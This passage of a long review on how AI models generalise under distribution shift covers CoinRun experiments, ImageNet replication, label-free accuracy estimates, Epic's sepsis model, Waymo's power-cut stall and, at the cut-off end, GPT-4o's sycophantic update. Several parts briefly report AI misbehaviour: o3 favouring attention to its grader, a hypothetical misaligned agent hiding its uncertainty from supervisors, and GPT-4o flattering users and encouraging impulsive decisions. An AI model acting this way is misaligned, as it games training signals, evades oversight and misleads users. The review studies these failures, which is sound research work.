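A related reply is that reinforcement learning needn't produce a model that cares about reward, because it strengthens whatever led to the rewarded action. Højmark and colleagues accept that a model can consistently earn high reward without representing reward at all. Their o3 results suggest that training can still favour attention to the grader, though the Olmo result suggests that it doesn't always. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) proposes a formal way to measure which training pressures make a trait more common, so that researchers could test such claims quantitatively.

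| Premise of Yudkowsky's argument | What the experiments found |
|---|---|
| Different rules can fit the safe training data equally well | They did, both in CoinRun and among networks that differed only in their random seed |
| Skills carry over further than the intended goal | They did in CoinRun; the models trained on strings of letters lost the skill as well |
| Training doesn't reliably favour the intended goal | Mixed: the wall in CoinRun and the grader in o3, but no such effect in Olmo 3 and broad improvement after OpenAI's trait training |
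| Developers can't rehearse the dangerous situation | Not tested |

This kind of experiment cannot test the last premise, because developers can rehearse any situation that an experimenter can stage safely. In a 2022 reply to Yudkowsky, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano accepted that developers may have only one attempt at the critical moment, but argued that they can learn from earlier failures. The experiments partly support him, because researchers have produced small versions of the problem and studied them at no great risk. The dispute is over whether these small versions resemble the dangerous one.

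### Agents that ask for help

Plaut starts from a premise close to Yudkowsky's. He treats alignment as a question about behaviour, so an agent that behaves well under supervision and badly without it has failed to generalise across that change. He argues that no training set can cover every situation, because the real world always produces new ones.

An agent also can't always work out the right action for itself. Plaut imagines a robot that learned to make coffee on an uncluttered surface and now finds a vase in the way. Breaking the vase could be good, bad or neutral, and the training data are compatible with all three. Constant human supervision becomes impractical as the number of robots grows, and human approval may come too late. Plaut proposes that agents detect unfamiliar situations themselves, ask for help, and take some safe action, such as doing nothing, until help arrives.

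Plaut and his collaborators tested this in CoinRun. The agent had learned to play with the coin on the right, but was tested with the coin in a random place. At each step it could continue or hand over to a mentor, who played the rest of the level. The aim was to score well without handing over too often. They compared it with an agent that decided at random, at the start of each level, whether to hand over. If the random agent hands over in 30% of levels, its average score is 30% of the way from the score it would get alone to the mentor's. A useful method of deciding when to hand over has to score higher than that at the same rate.

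Two simple methods of deciding when to ask for help did best. One asked when the agent gave no action a high enough probability. The other asked with a small fixed probability at every step, whatever the situation. An agent that has missed the coin is likely to spend longer in the level, so this second method gets it help more often. If it asks with a probability of 1% at each step, the agent has a 39% chance of having asked after 50 steps and a 99% chance after 500. More sophisticated detectors of unfamiliar inputs did no better than deciding at random at the start whether to ask. Plaut and his collaborators suspect that a small coin in a new place is a subtler change than those detectors are usually applied to.

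Plaut calls all the methods moderately successful at best. He points out that the fixed-probability method works only because running to the wall does no harm in CoinRun. If the wrong goal were destructive, the agent could do the damage well before it asked the mentor for help. The set-up also assumes that the mentor knows the right goal and is always available.

The proposal also assumes a cooperative agent, since a misaligned one could conceal its uncertainty and avoid asking. Plaut replies that he intends the method as part of training, not as a monitor for catching such agents after deployment. The agents in training would be uncertain about their true objective and so have a reason to ask. As for the burden on supervisors, he argues that nobody should deploy agents in high-stakes work without at least partial supervision. He thinks commercial pressure may lead companies to do so anyway,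 so he also studies agents that have to be cautious without any help.

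## Comparisons of many models on naturally shifted test sets

The CoinRun experimenters knew exactly what they had changed, but when a hospital buys a new scanner, or a satellite photographs a region ten years later, many things change at once and nobody has a full list. Researchers study natural shifts like these by training many models on the same data and testing each one twice, first on held-out data from the same source and then on data from another place or time. They plot one score against the other, with one dot per model. If the dots form a narrow band, a model's score on the first test is a good guide to its score on the second, even if every model has lost accuracy.

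### The rebuilt ImageNet test

By 2019, developers had been tuning image classifiers on the same ImageNet test photographs for almost ten years. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) tested whether this had inflated the models' scores. They collected 10,000 new photographs from Flickr, the source of the originals, and hired workers to check them under the original instructions. Most models' accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, but their ranking hardly changed. The model ranked first on the original test set came third on the new one, the fourth came first, and AlexNet stayed 64th.

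Chance can't explain the drop, because a test of this size has a margin of error of about one point. Reuse of the old test is also an unlikely explanation, because each extra point on the old test came with about 1.1 extra points on the new one. If developers had been fitting their models to the old photographs, the most recent models should have gained little on the new test. Recht and colleagues concede that reuse might still have inflated every score by the same amount.

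The researchers mainly suspected that the choice of photographs had caused the drop in accuracy. Each worker saw a grid of pictures and selected those that showed, say, a bobcat. The new test used photographs that 73% of workers had selected on average, close to the 71% for the originals. When the researchers instead used the photographs selected most often, which averaged 93%, accuracy was about 2 points higher than on the original test. Both new sets came from the same pool and had correct labels, but the method of choosing photographs changed accuracy by 14 points.

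In *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (2020), Logan Engstrom, Andrew Ilyas and colleagues later traced much of the drop to the way the new photographs were matched to the originals by selection rate. With only about ten workers per photograph, some photographs get a high selection rate by luck, so a set that appears to match the originals is somewhat harder. After the researchers corrected for this, only about 3.6 points of the drop remained unexplained.

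### Predicting one score from another

Recht and colleagues fitted a line to their ImageNet results:

new accuracy = 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2

A straight line can't hold everywhere, since this one predicts a negative accuracy for any model that scores below 18% on the original test. The fit improves on the probit scale, which converts each accuracy into a position on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 97.7% becomes about 2. Two models are enough to draw a line on that scale. The top-ranked network, PNASNet, went from 82.9% to 72.2%, and AlexNet went from 56.5% to 44.0%, which gives

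new position = 0.94 × original position − 0.31

The table compares both lines with the measured results for three other models. The last, Fisher vectors, predates the era of deep networks.

| Model | Original accuracy | Straight line predicts | Probit line predicts | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 66.7% | 66.7% | 67.0% |
| VGG-19 | 74.2% | 62.2% | 62.0% | 61.9% |
| Fisher vectors | 35.1% | 18.8% | 25.3% | 24.1% |

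Recht and colleagues present a simple model, only as an illustration, of how such a line could arise. Each classifier has a skill s, each photograph has a difficulty, and the chance of a right answer depends on the difference between them. If the difficulties follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², the accuracy on the probit scale is (s − μ) / √(σ² + 1). A second test with a different μ and σ gives another linear function of s, so the two accuracies lie on a line. A slope close to 1, as here, means that the new photographs were harder by roughly the same amount for every classifier.

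Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, looked for the same pattern elsewhere, with more than 3,000 models. R², the share of the variation in new scores that the line accounts for, was 0.996 for the rebuilt ImageNet test and 0.984 for satellite images from later years. On CIFAR-10 and a rebuilt version of its test, non-parametric nearest-neighbour classifiers fell on the same line as deep networks. Changing a network's size or training it for longer or on more data from the same source moved it along the line but not off it. The domain-adaptation bounds don't predict this regularity, because they only limit how far apart the two scores can be.

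Fitting the line requires labelling data from the new setting and testing several models on it, because scores on the original test alone don't determine the slope or the offset. A clinic with those labels could test its own model directly, so the line is more useful later, for estimating how another classifier trained on the same data would do in the new setting. The line is also better for separating good models from bad ones than for choosing between close competitors. For example, PNASNet scored 0.4 points higher than NASNet, a similar network, on the original test, but the two tied on the new one.

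### Shifts where the relation disappears or reverses

Miller and colleagues also found exceptions. In Camelyon17, models look for breast cancer in tissue images, and the shifted test set comes from a hospital absent from the training data. Models with 95% accuracy on the familiar hospitals ranged from about 50%, which is chance level, to 95% on the new one. Adding random noise to CIFAR-10 images also weakened the relation, with an R² of 0.44, but R² rose to 0.93 when the noise had the same statistical structure as the images.

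Pretraining on other data sometimes changed the line relating models' performance on the original test set to their performance on the shifted one. On wildlife photographs from new camera locations, networks pretrained on ImageNet followed a different line from networks trained only on the wildlife data, but on satellite images, networks with and without pretraining followed the same line.

Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-World Datasets*, found that better performance on familiar data can go with worse performance on shifted data. They retrained the last layer of ten networks trained on Camelyon17, using ten random seeds for each network and between one and ten passes through the data. Among versions of the same network, those that did better on the familiar hospitals generally did worse on the new one. The pattern was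 much clearer with a second training method, which pushed models to rely on different features.

A narrow choice of models can hide these falling trends. When Teney and colleagues plotted only the ordinary versions of all ten networks, trained for ten passes over the data, in one plot, the trends disappeared and the points formed a vertical band. Earlier comparisons varied the architecture instead, but different architectures often learn similar features.

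A misleading cue can cause such a reversal, in which models that score better on familiar data score worse on new data. If one clinic uses rulers in photos of suspicious moles and another uses them in photos of harmless moles, a classifier that relies more on rulers will do better at the first clinic and worse at the second. Memorisation can also contribute. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) reports a reversal on digits whose colour was a misleading cue, when some training labels were wrong and the models fitted every label. When the labels were correct, or training stopped before the models had fitted the wrong ones, models that scored better on familiar data also scored better on new data.

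### Whether the benchmarks contain the harmful shifts

Some researchers took the rarity of reversals as evidence that misleading cues do little harm in practice. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that the benchmarks are at fault. They derive conditions under which a shift can be used to test whether a model relies on a misleading cue, and show that under those conditions there should be no strong positive relation between accuracy on the original and shifted data. Most leading benchmarks do show this relation, so they conclude that these benchmarks can't test whether a method removes reliance on such cues. They recommend looking for natural interventions, such as a pandemic, that break the link between a cue and the right answer.

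This is a good reason not to treat the line as evidence that cues are harmless, but it doesn't show how often harmful shifts occur in deployment. If most real changes resemble the benchmarks, the line will usually predict performance fairly well.

A benchmark's average can also hide a harmful shift that the benchmark contains. In an invented example, model A beats model B at the familiar hospital. At the new hospital, A is right for 70% of one large group of patients and B for 72%, while for everyone else A is right 95% of the time and B 75%. If the large group makes up 77% of patients, A's overall accuracy is about 76% and B's is about 73%, so A still looks better although it is worse for most patients.

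Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched for groups like this in seven benchmark settings. Across models, accuracy on familiar chest X-rays had a correlation of 0.86 with accuracy on X-rays from a new hospital system. For a subset of 55,000 X-rays, 77% of the total, the correlation was −0.60. In PACS, where models recognise objects in sketches, the largest subset with a clearly negative correlation contained only 6% of the images.

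The search selected images because they lowered the correlation, so it is less surprising that it found a subset where the correlation reverses. Two checks make the result more convincing. The researchers chose the images using one group of models and measured the correlation on others, so the pattern was not peculiar to the models used in the search. They also found no reversal in random subsets or in the images most often misclassified. But a negative correlation shows only that better models tend to do worse on these X-rays, not how much worse. The difference could be ten points or half a point, and a hospital would need to know which. In the preprint, Salaudeen and colleagues describe the overall correlation as often an artefact of averaging, but in the conference version they write only that it can be one.

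Benchmarks that contain misleading cues rank training methods differently. *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (2024) compares methods on several such benchmarks by their accuracy on the group where each did worst. Results on Waterbirds, where the background is the misleading cue, were negatively correlated with those on NICO++, another collection with varied backgrounds. A developer who chose the best method on one would therefore tend to get a poor one on the other.

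### Estimating accuracy without labels

New inputs usually arrive before anyone has labelled them with the right answers, but developers can estimate a model's accuracy on them from how often models agree. Baek and colleagues found in 2022 that where models' accuracies on familiar and new inputs follow a line, the rates at which pairs of networks give the same answer tend to follow the same line. A developer can therefore fit the line to agreement rates, which require no labels, and use it to estimate a model's accuracy on new inputs from its accuracy on familiar ones.

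Agreement between networks overestimates their accuracy when they share a misleading cue. If they all rely on the ruler, they agree on wrong answers. *Accuracy on the Curve* (2023) found that agreement tracked accuracy almost perfectly without such cues but exceeded it when they were present, so the estimates were too optimistic when a warning was most needed.

Rosenfeld and Garg's disagreement discrepancy gives an upper limit on the error instead of a best guess. Mishra and Liu (2025), in *ODD*, explain the method and propose an improvement to it. The developer trains a second classifier, the critic, to agree with the model on familiar inputs and to disagree with it as often as possible on the new ones. The critic plays the part of an unfavourable truth, one that fits the familiar data but makes the model wrong elsewhere. With n familiar inputs and m new ones, the limit is

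new error ≤ familiar error + (disagreement on new inputs − disagreement on familiar inputs) + √((n + 4m) · ln(1/δ) / 2nm)

where δ is the permitted chance of failure. Suppose a model is wrong on 5% of familiar inputs, and the critic disagrees with it on 2% of those and 20% of the new ones. With 10,000 inputs of each kind and δ set to 1%, the limit is 5 + 18 + 3.4, or about 26%.

This bound is tighter than the older domain-adaptation bound because it depends only on disagreements with the model in use. But it assumes that the same labelling rule holds in training and deployment, and that the true answers differ from the model's by no more than the critic's do. Unlabelled data cannot confirm either assumption. If training fails to find a critic that disagrees enough with the model, the bound will be too low.

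Training pushes the critic to disagree with the model on new inputs and agree with it on familiar ones. Mishra and Liu noticed that these goals conflict when new inputs resemble familiar ones. As a result, the critic often disagrees more than necessary. Their overlap-aware version, ODD, trains another classifier to distinguish new inputs from familiar ones, and pushes the critic to disagree only to the extent that an input looks new.

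They tested both methods on image collections and one collection of online comments. Each method can use either a network's internal features or its logits, the final scores for each class. The table also includes ATC, which estimates accuracy from the model's confidence and gives no guarantee. The last column covers networks trained to produce similar internal features for familiar and new inputs, and the other two columns cover the remaining networks.

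| Method | Average distance from true accuracy | Accuracy overstated | Overstated, networks trained to match inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| ATC | 6.6 points | 71% of cases | 80% |
| Disagreement discrepancy, features | 28.4 points | 0% | 0% |
| Disagreement discrepancy, logits | 15.3 points | 1.1% | 25% |
| ODD, features | 25.4 points | 1.1% | 6.7% |
| ODD, logits | 11.9 points | 6.6% | 26.7% |

The limits should have failed at most 1% of the time. For ordinary networks, the original method with logits roughly met that target, while ODD gave limits closer to the true accuracy but failed more often. The 1.1% rate is a single failure in around ninety cases, which are too few to measure such a low rate precisely. For the networks in the last column, both logit-based limits failed about a quarter of the time. As with the matched representations in the theory of domain adaptation, such a network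 can represent data from the two sources similarly even when it does badly on one of them.

*ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared ten label-free methods on 29 shifted datasets, using 1,444 trained models. It did not include disagreement discrepancy or ODD. The study used rank correlation to measure how well each method's scores ordered the models by true accuracy, where 1 is a perfect order and −1 is the reverse. It counted a method as effective on a dataset if the correlation exceeded 0.7.

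| Dataset | What changed | Effective methods, out of 10 | Rank correlation for model agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | Artificial blur, noise and similar damage | 9 | 0.99 |
| ImageNet-V2 | The rebuilt ImageNet test | 5 | 1.00 |
| iWildCam | Wildlife cameras in new places | 0 | 0.51 |
| Camelyon17 | A new hospital | 2 | −0.64 |
| CheXpert | Chest X-rays of ill women only | 1 | −0.53 |

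The agreement method ranked models almost perfectly on the rebuilt ImageNet test but tended to rank them backwards at the new hospital. Most methods work on artificial damage, which is also the kind of shift earlier papers had mostly tested them on. Yu and colleagues suspect that misleading cues explain many of the failures, because five of the methods they rechecked worked fairly well on groups without a strong cue. A method can rank models correctly while overstating every accuracy by 20 points, so a good rank correlation does not show that a model is safe to use.

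### New problems for language models

The training text of language models is seldom public, so researchers usually treat a well-known benchmark as the familiar test, then write new problems or alter the old ones to create a shifted test.

The closest equivalent of the rebuilt ImageNet test is *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024). Hugh Zhang, Jeff Da and colleagues wrote over a thousand new word problems in the style of GSM8K, a popular benchmark. Some model families scored up to 8 points lower on the new problems than on the originals, but many of the strongest models of the time dropped little. Models that assigned higher probability to the text of the original problems tended to drop more, which suggests that contamination explained part of the drop.

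For *MATH-Perturb* (2025), Kaixuan Huang, Jiacheng Guo and colleagues made a simple and a hard change to each of 279 difficult competition problems. After a simple change, the original method of solution still works, as when "how many ways can five people stand in a row?" becomes a question about six people. A hard change makes that method fail, as when two of the people refuse to stand next to each other. OpenAI's o1-mini solved 46 fewer of the hard versions than of the originals, a drop of 16.5 points, and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking solved 36 fewer.

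Huang and colleagues found that models sometimes applied the original method without checking that it still fitted. But the changed problems may also be harder in themselves, so the drop may not be due to memorisation alone. Both models are now old, and their drops are a poor guide to those of current systems.

Rankings of language models vary more from one test set to another than those of the ImageNet classifiers. Guanhua Zhang, Ricardo Dominguez-Olmedo and Moritz Hardt compared 61 models on 24 benchmarks in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (2025). The released models often ranked differently even on benchmarks meant to measure similar skills, but the rankings agreed much better after the researchers fine-tuned every model on the same examples of a benchmark's task. Much of the disagreement therefore seems to come from how well each developer's training had prepared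 a model for a particular kind of test, whereas the ImageNet classifiers had all trained for the same task on largely the same photographs. However, people use language models as released, so the less stable rankings may be closer to what they experience.

The ARC Prize Foundation released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026 and designed it to make every task unfamiliar. Its interactive puzzles come without instructions, so players have to experiment to learn what each action does and what counts as success. People can solve all of them. According to the foundation, the best model at launch scored 0.50%. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness, the software that connects a model to the puzzles.

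The rise shows that a very low score on unfamiliar tasks can be out of date within months. The two scores belong to different models, so the rise doesn't show that a fixed model learned to generalise. It could come from a better general ability to explore or from practice on similar puzzles, because hiding the test puzzles doesn't stop developers from training on others like them. The score also depends on the harness. On the same day, Astra scored 99.9% on a second harness, which used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's context during a long task. The foundation treats 62.7% as the figure to compare with other models.

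## Prediction and driving systems observed after installation

Researchers who build a shifted test set choose its inputs and find the right answers before they evaluate any model. Once a hospital has installed a model, the model makes predictions for whichever patients arrive. Staff react to these predictions, which can change the outcomes the model was meant to predict. The right answers may not be known until days later, or ever, if nobody runs the test that would settle a diagnosis. Observing a model in use gives the most direct evidence about the deployment distribution, but this evidence is harder to interpret than a test score.

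### The Epic sepsis model at Michigan

Sepsis is an extreme reaction to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which sells medical-records software to more than half of US hospitals, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Hundreds of hospitals installed it. The model is a logistic regression with fixed coefficients, so it is parametric. According to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*, Epic based it on over 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015.

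Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis prediction model. The AUC (area under the curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so guessing gives 0.5. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, calculated an AUC of only 0.63 for 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan. The model raised alerts in 6,971 of these (18%) but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 cases of sepsis (67%). The 843 cases it caught were about 12% of the flagged patients, so staff would have had to check eight flagged patients to find one case. Only 183 of the 843 had not received antibiotics from clinicians in time.

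Much of the gap between 0.63 and Epic's figures came from different definitions of sepsis. University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains that Epic used billing codes to decide who had sepsis and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened. The Michigan researchers used a definition closer to the federal government's and discarded scores generated after a clinician had acted. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but its definition was not the one that matters to patients.

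The model also used antibiotic orders as a predictor. Doctors order antibiotics when they suspect an infection, so the order predicts sepsis well in old records but is no use for warning a doctor who suspects nothing. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* (Mirugwe, 2026) cites a later evaluation in which the model's success rate fell from 87% to 63% on data from before clinicians suspected sepsis, and to 53% on data from before they ordered a blood culture. Mirugwe concludes that the model had learned the clinicians' suspicion instead of the patients' physiology.

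Changing which patients count as having sepsis is a concept shift. The model also did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions, according to a later study described in University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. A test before release could have revealed both problems, since the Michigan study was retrospective and any hospital with suitable records could have done the same calculation before switching on the alerts.

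According to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, Epic replied that a higher alert threshold would suit doctors and nurses. Raising the threshold would reduce false alarms, but the model would miss even more cases. It would not change the AUC, which is calculated across all thresholds.

### Alerts during the first wave of COVID-19

In April 2020 the University of Michigan paused the sepsis alerts after nurses complained that there were too many. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, then counted alerts at Michigan and other hospitals. Between the third week before each hospital's first COVID-19 case and the third week after it, the number of patients fell by 35%, but daily alerts rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363. The share of patients who set off an alert rose from 9% to 21%.

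Hospitals had cancelled elective operations, so the remaining patients were sicker on average. This subpopulation shift could explain the higher share. Patients with COVID-19 were also a new kind of input, which no test in 2018 could have included. A developer could still have tested the model on a sicker mix of patients and estimated the number of alerts.

A hospital can count alerts daily and notice a change before any diagnoses are available to use as labels. The counts don't show whether the alerts are correct, however, and Wong and colleagues did not measure accuracy.

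### The second version

In 2022, Epic released a new sepsis model, built from decision trees, that hospitals can retrain on their own records. By August 2025, 95 healthcare organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, and more than 100 organisations still used the original. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) followed the new model at four health systems from the day each switched it on, across 227,091 encounters. The old model kept running in the background, so they could compare the two on the same patients.

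Two other groups tested the new version in silent mode, in which the software records scores without showing them to clinicians. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues studied a locally trained copy at Mass General Brigham, a Massachusetts hospital group (*Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, 2026). Tuttle, Maas and colleagues tested a copy without local training at Tufts Medicine, also in Massachusetts (*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, 2026 preprint).

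| Where | Version | AUC per hospital stay | Sepsis cases flagged | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan, 2018–2019 | 1 | 0.63 | 33% | 12% |
| Four systems, 2023–2025 | 1 | 0.65–0.84 | 60% | 7–14% |
| Four systems, 2023–2025 | 2, tuned locally | 0.82–0.92 | 60% | 13–26% |
| Mass General Brigham, 2024 | 2, trained locally | 0.89 | 82% | 11% |
| Tufts, 2024 | 2, not tuned | 0.86 | 62% | 14.5% |

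For the four systems, the researchers set the threshold at each site so that the model flagged 60% of cases. The new version did better than the old one at every site. Epic's own figures for the new version, 0.83 to 0.86, fell within the range that outsiders measured.

The score threshold that flagged 60% of sepsis cases was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia. Michigan would have caught fewer cases with Emory's threshold. Differences in sepsis prevalence can't by themselves explain the range of AUCs, because the AUC doesn't depend on prevalence. Wong and colleagues point to differences in the kind of sepsis, as the model did better at sites where more of it began early, in the emergency department, than at specialist centres where it more often developed during a long stay.

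The 60% also excludes patients who met the criteria for sepsis in the first hour without a blood count, because Epic advises against relying on scores from that hour if there is no blood count yet. At Michigan these patients were 30% of all sepsis cases. If they count as missed, the model caught about 42% of cases there.

Dutta and colleagues measured an AUC of 0.85, 0.89 or 0.94 for the same patients and scores at Mass General Brigham, depending on which of three standard definitions of sepsis they used. When they kept only scores from before the first order for a lactate test, which can be a sign that a clinician suspects sepsis, the AUC of 0.89 fell to 0.75. They found no decline over the study's five and a half months.

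Tuttle and colleagues found a bigger gap at Tufts without changing the definition. The usual calculation takes the highest score from each stay or, for patients with sepsis, the highest score shortly before it began. This gave an AUC of 0.86, with about six false alarms for every true one. But a nurse sees each alert as it comes and needs to know whether sepsis will follow soon. When the researchers scored the predictions hour by hour, looking eight hours ahead, the AUC fell to 0.62, with about 24 false alarms for every true one. Muting alerts for eight hours after each alarm, a common remedy for overload, lowered the AUC to 0.53, probably because early false alarms silenced useful later warnings. These results come from one health system, and Wong and colleagues got hourly-scale results of 0.75 to 0.85 with a different method and a twelve-hour window. Still, the Tufts comparison involved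 no shift in the data, so a disappointing result in use doesn't always mean that a model failed to generalise.

### When staff act on the alerts

An alert that helps prevent illness can make the model behind it look less accurate. Suppose that 100 patients are heading for sepsis and the model flags 60 of them. If prompt treatment stops 20 of the flagged patients from meeting the criteria for sepsis, the records will show 80 cases, 40 of them flagged. The measured share of cases caught falls from 60% to 50%, and the 20 prevented cases count as false alarms.

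The error can also go the other way. The definition that Wong and colleagues used counts a patient as having sepsis only if clinicians took a culture and gave antibiotics, so it misses patients whose sepsis nobody treated. An alert that prompts a doctor to do both can help turn a borderline patient into a recorded case, which the model then appears to have predicted. Recorded sepsis was about as common after the switch as before, and staff were already used to alerts from the old model, so the researchers think this bias was probably limited.

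Silent mode avoids the problem, but it can't show what staff will do with the alerts. At one major health system using Epic's model, staff acknowledged only 13% of alerts in 2023, according to Mirugwe. None of these studies of the second version measured whether it saved lives. Mirugwe contrasts Epic's model with TREWS, a sepsis system from Johns Hopkins University whose developers worked with nurses and doctors throughout. A study at several sites found lower mortality with TREWS, but the two systems differ in so many ways that the contrast can't isolate the cause.

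### Wildlife cameras and benchmark scores

In *Deep learning in biology faces a transferability crisis*, a Perspective article in *PLOS Biology*, O’Shea-Wheller and Murray (2026) object more broadly to developers using benchmark scores from before installation as evidence that a model will work in new places. Doing so assumes that the test data vary in the same ways as the deployment data. For a task such as finding one species in photographs from automatic wildlife cameras, no test set can cover all the possible combinations of distance, angle, background and other animals. O’Shea-Wheller and Murray conclude that most, if not all, current measures of transferability are severely misleading outside tightly constrained tasks.

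The most direct evidence comes from a network trained on over 3 million wildlife photographs from 18 US studies. It was right about 97% of the time on data from its training sources but as little as 36% of the time on other collections from the same region. New camera positions are a covariate shift, and a different mix of species would add a subpopulation shift. A developer could have found the problem before release by holding out entire studies instead of random photographs. The 36% figure is not typical, and it came from such a test on outside data rather than from monitoring in use.

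The other examples support the argument less directly. In work on the postures of birds in flocks, the models with the best standard scores were not the most accurate when researchers checked the results by hand, but this may reflect a fault in the scores rather than a shift in the data. In skin-lesion classification, accuracy did not predict resistance to adversarial examples, which are images deliberately altered to fool a network and are rare in a clinic.

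The claim of "most, if not all" is stronger than this evidence supports. On several natural shifts, including the rebuilt ImageNet test, scores on the old data closely predicted scores on the new data, though they did not at the new hospital in Camelyon17. The criticism applies more strongly to someone about to install a single model, because they usually have no labelled data from the new site with which to fit that relation.

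O'Shea-Wheller and Murray recommend that researchers publish their test images and state the conditions under which they expect a score to hold. They also want papers to link to preview tools, which are web pages where users can run a model on their own labelled images. They write that until better benchmarks exist, the only true evaluation is a test on data from the deployment.

With 1,000 independent labelled photographs, the usual margin of 3.9 points applies, but wildlife cameras often take bursts of the same animal, so an ecologist would need more photographs to reach that margin. A test in June is also weak evidence of how the model will perform in January snow. *The evaluation crisis in artificial intelligence‐driven computational biology* therefore calls for continuous monitoring and recalibration, but notes that academic groups seldom have the resources for it.

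### The San Francisco power cut

On December 20, 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco and put out its traffic lights. According to Jacobs, in *Waymo's robotaxis froze when San Francisco's traffic lights went dark*, Alphabet's robotaxi company Waymo had more than 800 cars in the Bay Area. Some stopped in the middle of intersections with hazard lights flashing. At 5:46 p.m. the mayor texted Waymo's chief executive that one of the cars was blocking a fire engine on its way to a fire, according to Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis* (2026). Waymo paused the service at 6 p.m. and resumed it the next day.

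Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company's cars treat an intersection with dark traffic lights as a four-way stop, but occasionally ask remote staff to confirm that it is safe to proceed. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution when its fleet was small, and they had worked in smaller power cuts. In this larger one, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark intersections, but they sent requests faster than staff could answer them, and the delays added to the congestion.

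A queue of this kind can grow suddenly. Suppose, with invented figures, that staff can answer ten requests a minute. Cars seldom wait long if eight requests arrive each minute, but if twelve arrive, the backlog grows by two a minute. After an hour, 120 cars are waiting, and the last will wait 12 minutes. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society pointed out that some robotaxis were also blocking others, which is hard to resolve if the operator treats each car as independent.

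Dark traffic lights had become far more common, a covariate shift, but the larger change was that hundreds of cars met them at once. A test that scored one car at one intersection at a time would have missed this, even with thousands of trials. A simulation of the whole fleet, including the remote staff, could have shown it before the power cut. Monitoring after the event relied partly on emergency workers and residents who posted videos. Waymo has published how many intersections its cars crossed, but not how many requests they made or how many got stuck, so outsiders can't calculate a failure rate.

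Waymo's remedy was to send the cars information about regional power cuts so that they could cross dark intersections more decisively. It also promised to revise its emergency procedures and its training for fire and police crews. Fewer requests should shorten the queue but would also remove some human checks, and another kind of emergency could cause a different surge. Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, said regulators should demand proof that the cars could cope with an earthquake, according to Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026).

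ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026) reports that Waymo cars were again involved in gridlock on the Fourth of July, and that the mayor then asked for state rules on robotaxis at major events and in emergencies. Holiday crowds are a different problem from dark traffic lights, so the July gridlock doesn't show that the remedy failed. In November 2026 California ordered Waymo off the state's freeways after encounters with construction zones, according to KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026).

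### Why published failures don't give a failure rate

Failures are more likely to be reported than successes. A robotaxi in front of a fire engine makes the news, but a hospital has little to report when its model works as expected. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 installations fail, and that half of the failures are published but only 1% of the successes. Readers would see 25 failures and about 10 successes, and might conclude that around 70% of installations fail when only 5% do. Published failures therefore prove that a kind of failure can happen, and often show how, but they don't show how common it is.

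Companies also select which data they report. *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, 2026) cites both Waymo's data, in which its cars have far fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers, and a CNN investigation that found disrupted emergency responses and close calls with pedestrians and cyclists. Both accounts can be right, because a stalled car that delays a fire engine does not appear in the crash statistics.

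Official records count all the AI-enabled medical devices that US regulators have authorised. There were 950 by November 2024, and recalls affected 60 of them, or about 6%, according to Mirugwe. This is not a failure rate, because some devices had been on the market for only a short time and a loss of accuracy does not lead to a recall if nobody has measured it.

Wong and colleagues' study of the second version of Epic's model comes closest to having an unselected sample here, because it included consecutive patients from the moment each site switched the model on, whatever the result. But it covered only four health systems, about 4% of the 95 organisations using the model. All four had researchers able to check the model and had tuned it to their own patients, so hospitals without such staff may get worse results.

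## Language models measured before and after release

Evaluators of Epic's sepsis model know what to check because it produces a single risk score, but a chatbot writes text on any subject, so its developer has to decide which kinds of bad answer to look for. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. Three days later, the company began withdrawing the update because it flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

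### What the checks on GPT-4o measured

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the checks that the update went through:

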